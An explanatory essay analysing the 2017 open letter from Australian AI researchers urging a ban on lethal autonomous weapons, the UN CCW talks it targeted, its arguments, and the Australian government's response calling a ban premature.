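# The 2017 open letter from Australian AI researchers urging a ban on autonomous weapons

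## The letter, its signatories and the UN talks it addressed

In November 2017, 122 researchers working in Australia on artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics asked the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, to support an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, organised their open letter, *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017). It is dated 2 November and was published on 6 November, together with a nearly identical letter from Canadian researchers to their prime minister, Justin Trudeau. The publication date comes from *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), an account of that month's UN meetings by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. The signatories wanted Australia to declare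 its support for a ban at governments' first formal UN talks on these weapons, which began in Geneva on 13 November.

### The weapons and the standard of control

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In The Conversation, Walsh gave the example of a Predator drone over Iraq whose remote pilot is replaced by a computer, which makes the final decision to fire the missile.

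It is hard to say which weapons count as autonomous. Some missiles already guide themselves after launch, and Walsh admitted to Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, that "fire and forget" sounds a lot like autonomy. Walsh explained that an earlier open letter had deliberately left the word undefined to give diplomats room to bargain. States had no agreed legal definition in 2017 and still have none. At the Geneva meeting, Norway described a system that can search for, identify and engage targets with lethal force and without human intervention. In its *Australian Statement* (2017), the Australian Government observed that governments had not yet agreed on a working definition or on how international law applies.

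The Australian letter relies on a standard called meaningful human control rather than a technical definition. Under this standard, a person, not the machine, judges whether a target is legitimate and decides to use lethal force. The word "meaningful" is important because somebody always switches a weapon on, and that alone could otherwise count as human control. The letter does not specify how much the person must know about the target or how close to the moment of attack they must decide.

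The people who had promoted the phrase did too, at least in part. Article 36 (2015), a British advocacy group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, told diplomats that it saw meaningful human control as a way of structuring the debate. It added that it would be very difficult for anyone to show such control over a fully autonomous system. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Wareham's (2016) *Report on Activities*, which covers an earlier round of talks. That wording looks easier to satisfy, because a commander can exercise judgment when deploying a weapon and then leave it to run.

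### The forum in Geneva

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the convention contains only general provisions. The rules on specific weapons are in five attached protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Any state party may propose another protocol at any time.

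Campaigners wanted a sixth protocol that would ban autonomous weapons pre-emptively, meaning before they were in general use. Their favourite precedent was the fourth protocol, in which states prohibited blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them.

The obstacle is that the CCW's parties act by consensus, so one state can block a decision, even with an objection that has nothing to do with weapons. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers' participation. The parties ended up holding their whole annual meeting informally.

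After three rounds of informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016, the parties decided in December 2016 to create a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records a plan for ten days of meetings in 2017, split into two sessions and chaired by Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India. The official presiding over the CCW that year cancelled the first session because several states had not paid their dues. Wareham notes that Brazil owed by far the most and had paid nothing since 2010. The GGE therefore first met on 13–17 November 2017, with 86 countries taking part.

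A GGE of this kind is more like a diplomatic conference than the panel of specialists its name suggests, and is open to all interested states and to non-governmental organisations. It works by consensus, like its parent body, and it could recommend a treaty but had no mandate to negotiate one. Australia could announce support for a ban in one sentence of an ambassador's speech, and no other state could veto that. The letter also asked Australia to work with others to conclude a new international agreement, which would require consensus if it was to be a CCW protocol.

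### Who signed

Walsh described the signatories as "122 faculty members" in the article for The Conversation, and the same words appear on the UNSW web page that hosts the letter, *Open Letter to PM of Australia*. The published list, which gives each signatory's position, mostly supports this description.

The signatories come from 22 universities. The largest groups are from RMIT University in Melbourne, with 14, and UNSW and Monash University, with 12 each. Forty-three people signed as professors, including adjunct and emeritus professors, and 27 as associate professors, together well over half the list. Walsh also mentioned about a dozen deans and heads of schools, which is accurate if deputy and associate deans are counted, as no full dean signed.

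"Researchers" is a more accurate term for the signatories than "faculty members", because the list includes postdoctoral researchers, a good number of research fellows and four people who give no university post. One of those four is Ross Quinlan, a machine-learning researcher who signed from the company Rulequest. The other three worked for Data61, the data-science arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Three more CSIRO or Data61 scientists listed honorary or adjunct university positions beside their government jobs. So six signatories were asking their own employer to change its policy, in a letter that opens by applauding the government's investment in Data61.

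The great majority of the signatories work in technical fields, including machine learning, data mining, planning, computer vision and language technology. Six are from the Australian Centre for Field Robotics at the University of Sydney. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, an adjunct professor at the Monash Bioethics Centre, is the only person who signed from an ethics post, and nobody signed from a law school or a department of strategic studies. The signatures are therefore good evidence of how a large part of a technical community regarded military use of its own work. They are much weaker evidence of whether a treaty would hold, because that depends on states.

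People could sign the letter without thinking a ban would be enough. Mary-Anne Williams, a robotics researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, signed it. Three months earlier, Williams had told IEEE Spectrum, in *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that enforcement would be "highly problematic". Williams also said a ban might stop countries such as Australia from developing defensive systems and leave them exposed to others that ignored it.

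### Two earlier letters

Walsh had already helped organise two international open letters on the same subject, which are easy to confuse with the Australian one.

The first, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), was released on 28 July at the main international AI conference in Buenos Aires. It addressed no particular government. It mainly warned of an arms race that would end with autonomous weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles, and it called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". More than 1,000 AI researchers had signed by the time of release. The total has since passed 34,000, but people outside the field could also sign. When there were about 20,000 signatories, fewer than 3,000 were AI and robotics researchers.

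In the second letter, released in August 2017 at the same conference's Melbourne meeting, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries, including Elon Musk of SpaceX and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, appealed to the CCW's member states. The number later rose to 137 founders from 28 countries, according to UNSW's *Open Letter to UN*, which is why both figures circulate. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that the aim was to show that industry shared the researchers' concern and to advance talks that had stalled because of unpaid dues.

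The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) does not call for a ban, although it is widely remembered as doing so. It asks governments to work at preventing an arms race and to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The word "ban" appears in the press release, which the institute republished as *Killer robots* (2017). The journalist Morris (2017) noticed the difference at the time and called the letter itself "more circumspect".

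The November letter borrowed heavily from the August one. Both warn of a "third revolution in warfare", with armed conflict on a larger scale and at speeds that humans cannot comprehend. The Australian researchers wrote that "many AI and robotics corporations", including Australian ones, had recently urged this. That is accurate for the warning, since founders of eight Australian companies had signed the August letter, but the researchers added the explicit demand for a ban. At least one person, Charles Gretton, signed both letters. He is listed in August as the founder of a company called Hivery and in November as a senior lecturer at the Australian National University.

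### The Canadian twin

The Canadian letter, *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017), has five named authors: the law professor Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Rich Sutton and Doina Precup. Bengio and Hinton had also signed the founders' letter in August. The Canadian letter matches the Australian one for most of its length, has the same date and makes the same two requests. Both letters place weapons without meaningful human control "on the wrong side of a clear moral line".

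The Australian and Canadian letters differ in their appeals to national pride. Kerr and his co-authors reminded Trudeau of the Ottawa Treaty, the international landmine ban that Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy had initiated in 1996, and added that Trudeau's father had first brought Axworthy into the cabinet. Lacking an equivalent, the Australians cited their country's record on nuclear non-proliferation and its recent election to the UN Human Rights Council, where a UN investigator, Christof Heyns, had raised the issue of autonomous weapons in 2013.

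Canada's precedent was the closer fit because it was an actual ban on a conventional weapon. But Canada launched the landmine negotiations outside the CCW, after talks there had produced only a weak revision of the convention's own mines protocol, as Wareham recounts in the 2016 report. Readers might therefore have concluded from the example that the CCW was the wrong place to seek a treaty.

The Canadian letter had 216 signatories on release, according to The Independent's *‘Killer robots’ that can decide whether people live or die*, which also misattributes a statement by Kerr to Walsh. The total later passed 650, but comparing it with Australia's 122 is not a fair measure of enthusiasm, because the University of Ottawa's *An Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada* invited Canadians in general to sign.

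### The twentieth country

Each letter asked its prime minister to make his country the 20th to take a stand against such weapons. The number came from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' running tally, *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2017), which listed 19 states in favour of a ban. Pakistan was the first, in May 2013. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and the Holy See followed in 2014, then Bolivia, Ghana, the State of Palestine and Zimbabwe in 2015. Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua joined in April 2016, and Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Venezuela that December.

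Neither letter named these states. Three of them, Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe, had not become parties to the CCW. None belonged to NATO, so Canada would have been the alliance's first member on the list, and Australia, a close ally of the United States, would have stood out almost as much. Which country came 20th therefore probably mattered more than reaching that number. The 20th place was filled within a week, when Brazil and Iraq called for a ban on the first day of the Geneva meeting. Uganda did so on the last day, which brought the campaign's count to 22.

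In April 2016 Australia's delegation told the CCW that existing international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, was sufficient to deal with autonomous weapons. That December, in the Australian Government's *Statement by Australia* (2016), Ambassador John Quinn supported setting up the GGE and warned that the technology could reach armed groups, but called a sweeping prohibition "premature". The researchers' letter asked the government to abandon this position, then less than a year old, without mentioning it. Julie Bishop, the foreign minister, repeated the position in her reply.

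## The letter's requests and arguments, premise by premise

The researchers asked Australia to declare its support for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at that month's CCW meeting, and to promise that it would join other governments in concluding a treaty to put the ban into effect. Both requests concern diplomacy. The signatories did not ask the government to halt any weapons programme of its own, although Heyns, the UN investigator they quoted, had recommended something close to that. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) called for national moratoria and a high-level panel, but did not propose a treaty ban.

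The signatories also left open which activities a ban would cover. Heyns listed several that weapons treaties typically restrict, including research, testing, stockpiling, transfer and use. In its count of 26 states in favour of a ban, Human Rights Watch (2018) listed China as supporting a ban on use only, which would leave China free to develop and build the weapons.

### A broad subject line and a narrower request

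The subject line, *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, is much broader than either request. Taken literally, it would cover a missile that uses machine vision to follow a target a pilot has chosen. The researchers used similar language once more, urging a "firm global stand against weaponizing AI", but in the next sentence they narrowed their objection to lethal autonomous weapons "that remove meaningful human control" over which targets are legitimate and whether to use lethal force. They even listed the military among the fields that AI products were already helping to improve.

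The narrower wording is ambiguous. "That remove meaningful human control" could describe all lethal autonomous weapons, or only some of them, which would leave the rest lawful. The media kit for the letter's Canadian counterpart supports the second reading, since Kerr and colleagues spoke there of banning "any AI systems that would remove meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch likewise regards a duty to keep such control as effectively the same as a ban on weapons that lack it.

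On that reading, armed forces could keep using AI for navigation, logistics, surveillance and bomb disposal. They could also use software to find possible targets, as long as a person judged each one and decided whether to fire. So the researchers were asking for a narrower ban than the subject line suggests.

### Four weapons tested against the letter

A Reaper, a large armed drone that a crew flies by satellite link, would remain lawful because the crew choose the target and fire. Heyns made the same distinction in a May 2013 statement that Lawfare reprinted, noting that drones still have a "human in the loop". Russell, an AI researcher who signed both of the earlier international letters, also excludes remotely piloted aircraft (Russell, 2022). The Reaper's status would be less certain if software proposed the targets and the crew approved them all without looking.

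If a computer replaces the crew, as in Walsh's example, the drone clearly falls within the ban. The aircraft and its missiles are the same, but no person decides whether to fire. Adding a supervisor with a veto might not make the drone lawful. Heyns warned that a machine may decide in nanoseconds, using information its supervisor cannot practically see, in which case the human is effectively out of the loop.

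A ship's automatic gun is harder to classify. The Australian Navy uses close-in weapons that can find, assess and shoot at incoming missiles without an operator. Galliott (2015), in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, argued that these guns already met the definition in the 2015 open letter, and that nobody minded because they fire far out at sea, where they are very unlikely to kill a civilian. Walsh replied in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, published in The Conversation, that the 2015 letter sought to ban only offensive weapons: "We have nothing against defensive weapons." But the 2017 Australian letter does not contain the word "offensive", so its signatories could no longer give this answer.

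Russell offers a better one, that antimissile systems are autonomous but not lethal because their targets are missiles, not people. This covers a gun firing at a missile but not every use of the same gun, since Heyns's description of the American Phalanx system includes aircraft among its targets, and aircraft may have crews. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) makes a similar point about the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, which count as lethal autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition when they run in "auto-fire" mode. The ship's gun therefore probably stays lawful against missiles, but the researchers would have needed an explicit exception to make that certain.

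The hardest case is a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles an area until it finds something to hit. Israel's Harpy, which was already in service when Heyns wrote, searches for radar transmitters and destroys them. A person chooses the class of target and launches the weapon, which then selects the particular radar. The Harpy is lawful if a person can determine "the legitimacy of targets" by approving a whole class in advance, but not if someone has to judge each target. Two governments could endorse the letter's wording and still disagree about this weapon, which is a serious weakness in a proposed treaty standard.

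### Whether delegating the decision to kill is wrong in itself

The researchers supported their "clear moral line" by quoting Heyns, who said that machines "lack morality and mortality" and that "many people believe" machines should therefore not have power over human life and death. Heyns's written report has the same sentence without "many people believe".

Heyns reasoned that a person who decides to kill has to take responsibility for the death and may hesitate or show mercy, none of which a machine can do. Delegating the decision to a machine therefore removes deliberation and may leave nobody morally responsible. The argument applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and it would hold even if machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Heyns called the issue an "overriding consideration" because no amount of technical competence could excuse something inherently wrong. But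 he posed it as a question for governments to pause and consider, while the Australian researchers treated it as settled.

So did Ian Kerr, the lead author of the Canadian letter, who said that delegation crosses a moral line "no matter which side builds or uses them". He compared delegation to playing Russian roulette with other people's lives. The comparison fits unreliable machines better than reliable ones, because much of what is wrong with Russian roulette is the gamble.

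Critics reply that the machine doesn't decide anything. Galliott, who had once supported the campaign for a ban, pointed to the programmers, commanders and governments behind every robot. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who signed the letter, gives the most careful version of this objection in *Robots and respect* (2016). He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that soldiers must treat even their enemies as persons, so that an attack is something one person does to another. If the robot does the killing, that relationship is missing. But the robot may be only a tool. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know who will die, and a landmine kills whoever sets it off. If respect for the enemy is possible with those weapons, it is hard to see why a commander who launches a robot could not show it too.

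Sparrow responds that respect depends partly on convention. Ideas of what counts as mutilating a corpse vary, yet mutilation is a war crime even though the dead do not suffer. He applies the same reasoning to killer robots, taking public hostility to them as evidence that most people think killing someone with one treats the victim "like vermin". In his view, a commander who sends the robot expresses that contempt, however accurate the robot is. He admits that this makes the case against the weapons "(much) weaker than critics of these systems might prefer", but thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

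Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, were not persuaded that autonomous weapons differ morally from accepted ones. They suggested that where an army may send soldiers, it can respectfully send machines instead if it expects them to cause fewer civilian casualties. Sparrow (2016) acknowledged in his rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?*, that it is hard to call a weapon evil in itself because of its effects on civilians. Even anti-personnel mines, for example, can be used defensively in marked fields that civilians cannot enter. The case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves therefore depends mainly on the argument about respect.

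The moral premise still holds after this exchange, but the moral line is less clear than the researchers claimed. Shared revulsion can be a good reason for a treaty, since treaties are one way states settle what is acceptable in war. But revulsion can fade as people get used to the machines, and someone who never felt it has little reason to support a treaty on that basis.

### Scale and speed

The researchers took their warning about the scale and speed of future wars almost word for word from the founders' letter that the Future of Life Institute published in August. They changed "once developed" to "if developed", which suits a demand for prevention, and left out the founders' warnings about terrorists, despots and hacking.

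The claims about scale and speed are both plausible. Each Reaper needs a crew and a satellite link, and Sparrow notes that the available bandwidth limits how many such drones can fly at once. A drone that chooses its own targets needs no crew or link, so a military could deploy as many as it could build and maintain. On speed, Heyns observed that humans had in some respects become "the weakest link in the military arsenal", because machines react faster and remote control adds a delay. He added that autonomous systems may behave unpredictably, especially when they encounter other autonomous systems.

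This gives a reason for human control that does not rely on the moral line. If a person must judge every target, the number of attacks cannot exceed what the available people can properly consider. But that limit disappears if one person may approve a whole class of targets for a thousand Harpies. A ban's effect on the scale of war would therefore depend on which kind of approval it required, and the letter leaves that open.

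Speed is also an argument against the ban. If the faster side wins, an armed force that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Sparrow accepts that in some future battles only autonomous weapons may react quickly enough to survive. Walsh came close to conceding the point in later evidence to the UK Parliament, *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*. He predicted swarms that would overwhelm conventional forces, and said defence would be possible only "with other autonomous systems". This is a problem for the Australian letter, which contains no exception for defence.

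The natural reply is that this is a reason to restrain all states together. Sparrow argues that military competition drives the development of these weapons, so a global treaty may be the only way to stop it. The researchers' requests fit this reasoning, since Australia could have supported a ban in Geneva without giving up any weapon unilaterally. But the reply works only if rival states join the treaty and obey it.

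### Moral leadership

The researchers' last argument appealed to Australia's standing. They said the government could "reclaim its position of moral leadership", which it had shown on nuclear non-proliferation, by supporting a ban. They added that Australia would be known as a leader in AI technology only if it also paid attention to the legal, ethical and social implications.

The nuclear example was badly timed, because earlier in 2017 most of the world's governments had negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons and Australia had stayed away. The government said the treaty did not offer a practical path to disarmament, according to the South China Morning Post's *Australia will boycott global summit on treaty to ban nuclear weapons*. Australia had also voted against holding the negotiations. People for Nuclear Disarmament's *Letter to Julie Bishop re NY Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Meetings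 June15-July7 NY* (2017) reproduces a Senate motion that urged the government, without success, to take part. The Conversation's *As an historic nuclear weapons treaty is reached* attributes Australia's absence to the belief that American military power, including its nuclear weapons, guarantees Australia's security.

The researchers' wording was accurate, but non-proliferation is different from a ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading while five recognised nuclear powers still hold them, so Australia could champion it while relying on the American arsenal. A ban on autonomous weapons would apply to the United States too, so the closer precedent was the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which Australia had just boycotted.

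The appeal still has some merit. The word "reclaim" implies that Australia had lost its position, and Walsh knew this. In SBS's *Open letter calls UN to ban 'killer robots'* (2017), he called the country "rather unhelpful" on autonomous weapons and said it seemed more careful to follow the American lead. Australia had a better record on other weapons. The anti-nuclear campaigner Tim Wright told Green Left that it had never before boycotted disarmament negotiations, and pointed out that it belonged to the treaties banning chemical weapons, biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. The researchers would have done better to cite those treaties. Leadership is a reason to support a ban only if the ban is a good idea, so this argument depends on the other two.

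### What Walsh argued in his own name

In his article for The Conversation, Walsh made four further claims that are not in the letter and that the other 121 signatories did not sign. He claimed that existing machines would make mistakes, that an arms race would follow without a ban, that autonomous weapons would be weapons of mass destruction, and that stigma could restrain their use.

Walsh said he was "most worried not about smart AI but stupid AI", because current technology could not make life-or-death decisions correctly. Sparrow's examples show why this worry was reasonable. A machine has to distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and a wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. It also has to recognise that an old tank in a playground is there for children to climb on. But Sparrow thinks machines could identify targets reliably in narrower settings, such as combat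 between submarines or aircraft. Walsh expected the weapons to improve, and in evidence to the UK Parliament he described their future accuracy as superhuman. The argument that these weapons make mistakes therefore gets weaker as the technology improves, but the letter's moral argument does not.

By 2025 both sides in the war in Ukraine were using small drones whose software could steer the final approach to a target an operator had already selected, even if jamming cut the radio link. This shows that software can follow a chosen vehicle in combat. Deciding whether a person is a lawful target is much harder, and neither side publishes reliable figures on how often its software picks the wrong target.

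Walsh (2017), in *Beware the Killer Robots*, was equally definite about competition, predicting an arms race "if we don't get a ban in place". That forecast has held up well so far. By 2025 Russia and Ukraine were rapidly copying and countering each other's drones, and the United States and China were investing in autonomous systems. This does not show that a ban would have prevented the competition. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank, also foresaw a possible arms race in 2017, but he thought it was unavoidable and told SBS that Australia should maintain its edge.

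The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" fits some autonomous weapons much better than others. Walsh justified it by saying that one programmer could control a whole army, which makes sense for large swarms but makes little sense for his own example of a single drone with a computer for a pilot. He also wrote that all other weapons of mass destruction were banned or about to be, and that the nuclear treaty had reached the 50 signatures it needed to become law. The treaty needed 50 ratifications, which it didn't reach until October 2020.

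Walsh hoped that a ban would make autonomous weapons as unacceptable as chemical ones. He had argued in 2015 that stigma limits the use of chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, even though some states break the bans or never join them. In *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, he adds that chemical weapons are cheap and easy to produce, and that countries do not need their own to deter others from using them because economic, diplomatic and other military deterrents are available.

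Davis objected that nobody could verify such a ban, and that Russia, China and North Korea would not sign it. Verification is especially difficult with software, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may look identical, and a government could install different software as soon as the inspectors left. Chemical weapons need factories and stockpiles, and their victims carry traces of the poison, but investigators may be unable to tell from the wreckage after a drone strike whether a person or a program chose the target.

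Heyns suggested that autonomous weapons should carry recording devices and that someone should review the footage after every lethal use. Similar records could show whether a person had approved an attack, but the attacking state would hold them and could refuse to release them. Some bans work without inspections. The blinding-laser protocol has none, and Walsh pointed out in 2015 that no army was using blinding lasers in Syria or on any other battlefield. States gave up relatively little when they renounced those lasers, but they would give up much more with autonomous weapons if Walsh is right about how effective swarms will be.

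## Why the government called a ban premature

The researchers wrote to Malcolm Turnbull, but Julie Bishop, the foreign minister, answered them. She dated her reply 1 March 2018, according to an endnote in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2022–23* (2024), a submission to a parliamentary committee. The submission quotes one phrase from the reply, that the government considered it "premature to support a pre-emptive ban" on these weapons. According to Walsh's two-sentence summary of the reply on the UNSW page, the government would stay active in the CCW and the GGE, was committed to Article 36 reviews, and promised that there would always be "human interaction" with autonomous weapons.

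At the November 2017 meeting where the researchers had wanted Australia to back a ban, its delegation again called a "sweeping prohibition" premature, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017* (2017). In the same speech, the delegation warned that cheap autonomous weapons could spread and that the technology would leave no "traceable precursor materials". The government therefore shared the researchers' view that the weapons were dangerous, but disagreed with them about what to do.

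### The case for waiting

The delegation explained its reasons more fully a year later in the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018). It said that states had not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and had no broad understanding of the technology, and that some doubted such weapons existed or ever would. It also argued that LAWS had to comply with international humanitarian law like any other weapon, and that autonomous technology could help avoid civilian casualties. The government also trusted national legal reviews to catch unlawful weapons.

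The commission replied that Australia could write its own definition, as China had done. But China's example shows that a definition may achieve little. It describes a weapon that works without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any armed force would want one. Australia's delegation said in 2018 that uncontrolled or unpredictable systems "have no military utility", so a ban on such weapons would not have deprived Australia of anything it considered useful.

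Australia had its own terms for degrees of autonomy. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, a chapter of the committee's report on the Defence inquiry, describes an Army scale with four levels, from "remote operated" to "autonomous". At the top level, a human starts the process and the system then acts independently. The government can fairly respond that a national definition does not bind other states, and the commission accepts that international regulation needs an agreed definition. But states can settle definitions while they negotiate, as they did for cluster munitions in 2008.

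The claim that existing law applies is true, but it does not settle the harder question of how that law applies. Moyes (2019), writing for the advocacy group Article 36, noted that no state disputed the claim and warned that such assertions can become "a comfortable mantra for states". Australia itself said in its 2017 speech that states had reached no common understanding of how the law applies. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the Australian Army Journal, still treat this as an open question.

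Responsibility for war crimes is one example. A commander answers for a subordinate's crime only if the commander knew or should have known of it and failed to act. The commission doubted that commanders would understand a weapon's software well enough to meet that test, which could leave nobody liable. In reply to this concern, Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, told the parliamentary committee that the existing rules can in principle deal with any new technology, although many may need fresh interpretation. He added that if no individual had the necessary intent, the state that chose to use the weapon is still responsible.

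That gives victims someone to hold to account, but it would not put anyone in prison. It also does not address the letter's moral objection that delegating the decision to kill is wrong even when the result is lawful. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons* quotes the government as saying it "remains to be convinced new international law is required". The article argues that existing law was written without machine autonomy in mind, so new rules have to deal with human control directly.

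In its 2018 statement, the government addressed civilian harm only by saying that the benefits of autonomous technology include fewer civilian casualties. The commission listed the reasons supporters usually give: machines do not get tired or frightened, do not want revenge, and may react faster, using more information. In a 2020 concept paper, the Australian Defence Force (ADF) went further, suggesting that autonomous systems might one day comply with humanitarian law and would then be preferable to human operators. The commission objected that machines would struggle to recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier, and that facial recognition had worked less well on women, people of colour and people with disabilities.

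Some of this evidence will date quickly, since the facial recognition studies the commission cited are from 2018 and 2019. The commission also claimed that no technical progress could enable AI to apply the rule of proportionality, because AI cannot understand the value of a human life. This seems too strong. The rule forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and people can test whether a machine can comply with it in a particular setting.

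The government's argument also has a gap, because much of the benefit it claimed could come from better guidance, navigation and missile defence, which a ban on weapons without meaningful human control would largely still allow. For the benefits to count against the ban, the government needed to give cases in which removing the human decision saves civilians, and it gave none in its 2018 statement. It asked the GGE to look at humanitarian benefits more closely in 2019.

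### Whether the time could ever be right

Only some of the government's reasons could lapse with time, although calling a ban premature suggests that one will be appropriate later. States might agree on a definition and come to understand the technology better. But if existing law is enough, or if autonomy saves civilians, there is reason to oppose a ban at any time. The government did not say in its 2017 or 2018 statement what would have to happen before Australia would support a ban.

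The government also wanted to better understand how the weapons might be used in conflict. But if states wait to see how armies use them, any ban they agree on will no longer be pre-emptive. The government could reply that states that legislate too early may prohibit the wrong things. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem because those weapons, unlike autonomous ones, were easy to describe.

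If a ban was premature because states did not agree on one, the situation had already changed by July 2021. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, found that a majority of the CCW's parties agreed on the need for a new treaty. But the CCW decides by consensus, so Australia could help prevent agreement by continuing to call a treaty premature.

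Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that Australia told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that "the time is not yet ripe", and that it had been saying the same thing for a decade. SafeGround's *Australia Drags its Feet on Autonomous Weapons Regulation* reports that Labor MP Andrew Leigh called Australia's approach "somewhat opaque" while his party was in opposition, but Labor kept the same position after taking office in 2022.

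The Strategist's *Should Australia be LAWSless* reports that Australia also claimed a core interest in fielding defensive autonomous systems, and that its position mirrored those of some of its allies. This interest gave the government grounds to oppose a broad ban even if states agreed on a definition and understood the technology well, so calling a ban premature was in practice hard to distinguish from refusing one.

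### "Human interaction" and a weapon launched hours earlier

Bishop's promise of "human interaction" is much easier to satisfy than the letter's standard of meaningful human control, though the two sound similar. For example, a commander might launch a loitering munition at six in the morning with instructions to destroy any mobile missile launcher in a certain area. At eleven it finds one parked beside a house where a family has been sheltering since dawn, and attacks.

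Engineers decided what the software should recognise, lawyers reviewed the weapon, and the commander chose the area and launched it, so there was plenty of human interaction. But nobody judged whether this particular launcher was a legitimate target where it stood at eleven o'clock. Like the Harpy, the weapon meets the letter's standard only if a person may approve a whole class of targets in advance.

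The five-hour search time matters because the commander's information goes out of date. If the same weapon could search for only ten minutes, over open sea where the commander knew there were no civilian ships, the decision to launch would be much closer to a decision about the target. A government that wanted "human interaction" to mean control could limit the search time and area, and require the weapon to abort if the scene changed. Walsh mentions no such limits in his summary.

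The CCW's parties later adopted similarly flexible language, agreeing in 2019 that human-machine interaction could take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. The commission reported that Australia resisted any rule requiring a person to make "trigger-pull" decisions. The commission accepted that controls should cover a weapon's whole life, but wanted a significant part of them to apply while the weapon is operating. It recommended that the ADF always have an "informed human in the loop", meaning someone who actively scrutinises the machine's output and knows that people tend to trust machines too much.

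### How an Article 36 review works

The other safeguard Bishop offered was legal review. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The commission's submission describes how Australia conducts these reviews.

The Chief of the Defence Force has directed that all new and modified weapons be reviewed before operational use. Specialist lawyers in Defence's Directorate of Operations and Security Law conduct the review in one or more stages. They determine whether the item is a weapon, describe its normal use and technical details, and then compare it with the principles in the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, chiefly that weapons must be able to distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause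 unnecessary suffering. Defence told the parliamentary committee that it will not deploy a weapon it cannot use lawfully.

The commission called Article 36 reviews a critical safeguard, but Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, shows that the judgement they require is much harder for an autonomous weapon than for a rifle. Sanders, a former Army legal officer, notes that testers can measure how often a bullet hits its target at a given distance. With an autonomous weapon, they must also check whether the software correctly recognises the objects it may strike, and whether it will abort if something else comes within range of the blast. Someone must then decide how many errors are acceptable, and Article 36 does not give a figure.

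The commission complained mainly about secrecy. States do not have to disclose the results of their reviews and face no penalty for failing to conduct them. Few states have the capacity to do so. Australia has the lawyers it needs, but other states' lack of capacity weakens its argument that reviews can deal with the problem internationally.

A more basic limit of reviews is that they check weapons against existing rules. If no rule requires a person to judge each target, a reviewer has no grounds to reject a weapon for attacking targets that no person has judged. Article 36 (2017) therefore suggested using stronger national reviews to implement a future international commitment on human control. The government, by contrast, cited reviews as a reason a treaty was not yet needed.

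The government has tried to improve the reviews. UNODA lists an August 2024 Australian working paper on expert meetings that Australia organised about the legal review of autonomous weapons. Better methods would address the complaint about capacity, but reviewers would still have no rule on human control to apply.

### The "system of control"

In March 2019 Australia gave the GGE a working paper explaining what it understood by control, titled *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (as listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). According to Sanders, the paper's central idea is that people control a weapon through many decisions over its life, of which the decision to fire is only one.

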